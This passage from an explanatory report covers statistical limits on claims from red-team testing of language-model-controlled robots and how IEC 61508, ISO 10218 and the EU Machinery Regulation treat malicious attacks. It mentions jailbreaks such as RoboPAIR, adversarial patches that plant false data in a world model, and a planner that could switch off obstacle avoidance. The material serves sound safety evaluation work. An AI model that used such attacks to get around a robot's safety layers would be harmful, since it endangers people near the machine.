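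| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 109 | 2.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success.

The bound is weaker when some of the attempts are repeats. If 35 attempts amount to only seven independent results, it rises to 35%. The 109 rejections in the AuthGuard-R trials would give a bound of 2.7% if they were independent, but they clearly were not.

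The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose one type of attack always gets past every layer, but the testers' method produces it only once in 100 attempts. A test of 35 attempts would have about a 70% chance of missing it. The 8% bound would still be correct for that method, but an attacker who knew about this type of attack would succeed every time. RoboGuard's 35 physical trials used static attacks, so they don't bound an adaptive attacker's success rate.

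Testers can bound the success rate of adaptive attackers by counting each team's whole search as one trial. If ten independent teams with the same budget all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another team like them would succeed is 26%. This bound is much weaker than one based on thousands of individual attempts, but it is closer to what the hospital wants to know. It doesn't apply to a team with a larger budget or a better method.

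### What the standards ask about malicious acts

Functional-safety engineers work mainly with faults and mistakes, for which they have failure rates and corrections such as the beta factor. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, they should also consider malicious or unauthorised acts when they analyse hazards. The standard recommends a security analysis if such an act is reasonably foreseeable, but leaves the methods to other standards. Its numerical targets limit dangerous failures of safety functions, but none sets a maximum success rate for an attacker.

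Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, and Part 2 covers the applications and work cells built around them. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where a breach could affect safety. The standard was not written for service robots in public places, so the hospital delivery robot probably falls outside it. As standards, the two parts have no legal starting date of their own and bind a manufacturer only where a law or contract calls for them.

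### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. A Northern Ireland Assembly document gives the same date and confirms that the regulation also applies in Northern Ireland.

The regulation requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". A hospital visitor who puts up a false notice is plainly a third party, but a malicious owner may not be. Published attacks such as RoboPAIR make it harder for a manufacturer to argue that a jailbreak was unforeseeable. However, the duty applies only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", and the text does not specify how much effort an attack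 must take before a manufacturer is excused for failing to prevent it.

Several other requirements are relevant to joint failure. Protective devices must not be easy to bypass, and neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in ways that could create a hazard. A planner that can turn off obstacle avoidance would be hard to reconcile with either rule. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against intentional corruption, and the machine must record evidence of any intervention in its software. Replacing the plan checker's rules would clearly count as corruption, but an adversarial patch might not, because it leaves the software unchanged and only causes the vision model to write false information into the world model.

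For machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, the control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". This requirement is similar to AuthGuard-R's idea of a signed mission, but the wording leaves open whether a language model that no longer learns counts as self-evolving.

When the European Commission sorts machines into groups that need stricter assessment under the regulation, it must consider past harm, including at least four years of accident data. A weakness that no attacker has yet used would not appear in those data. The regulation partly allows for this, because uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology can also put a machine with a serious potential risk into the strictest group.

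The rules for AI in machinery are still changing. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the omnibus entered into force on 27 July and moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on suitable standards adopted under the AI Act. EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation, but that the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply in full. A manufacturer selling a language-model-controlled robot in early 2027 may therefore have to show that the robot withstands foreseeable malicious attempts without having a harmonised standard for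 testing this.
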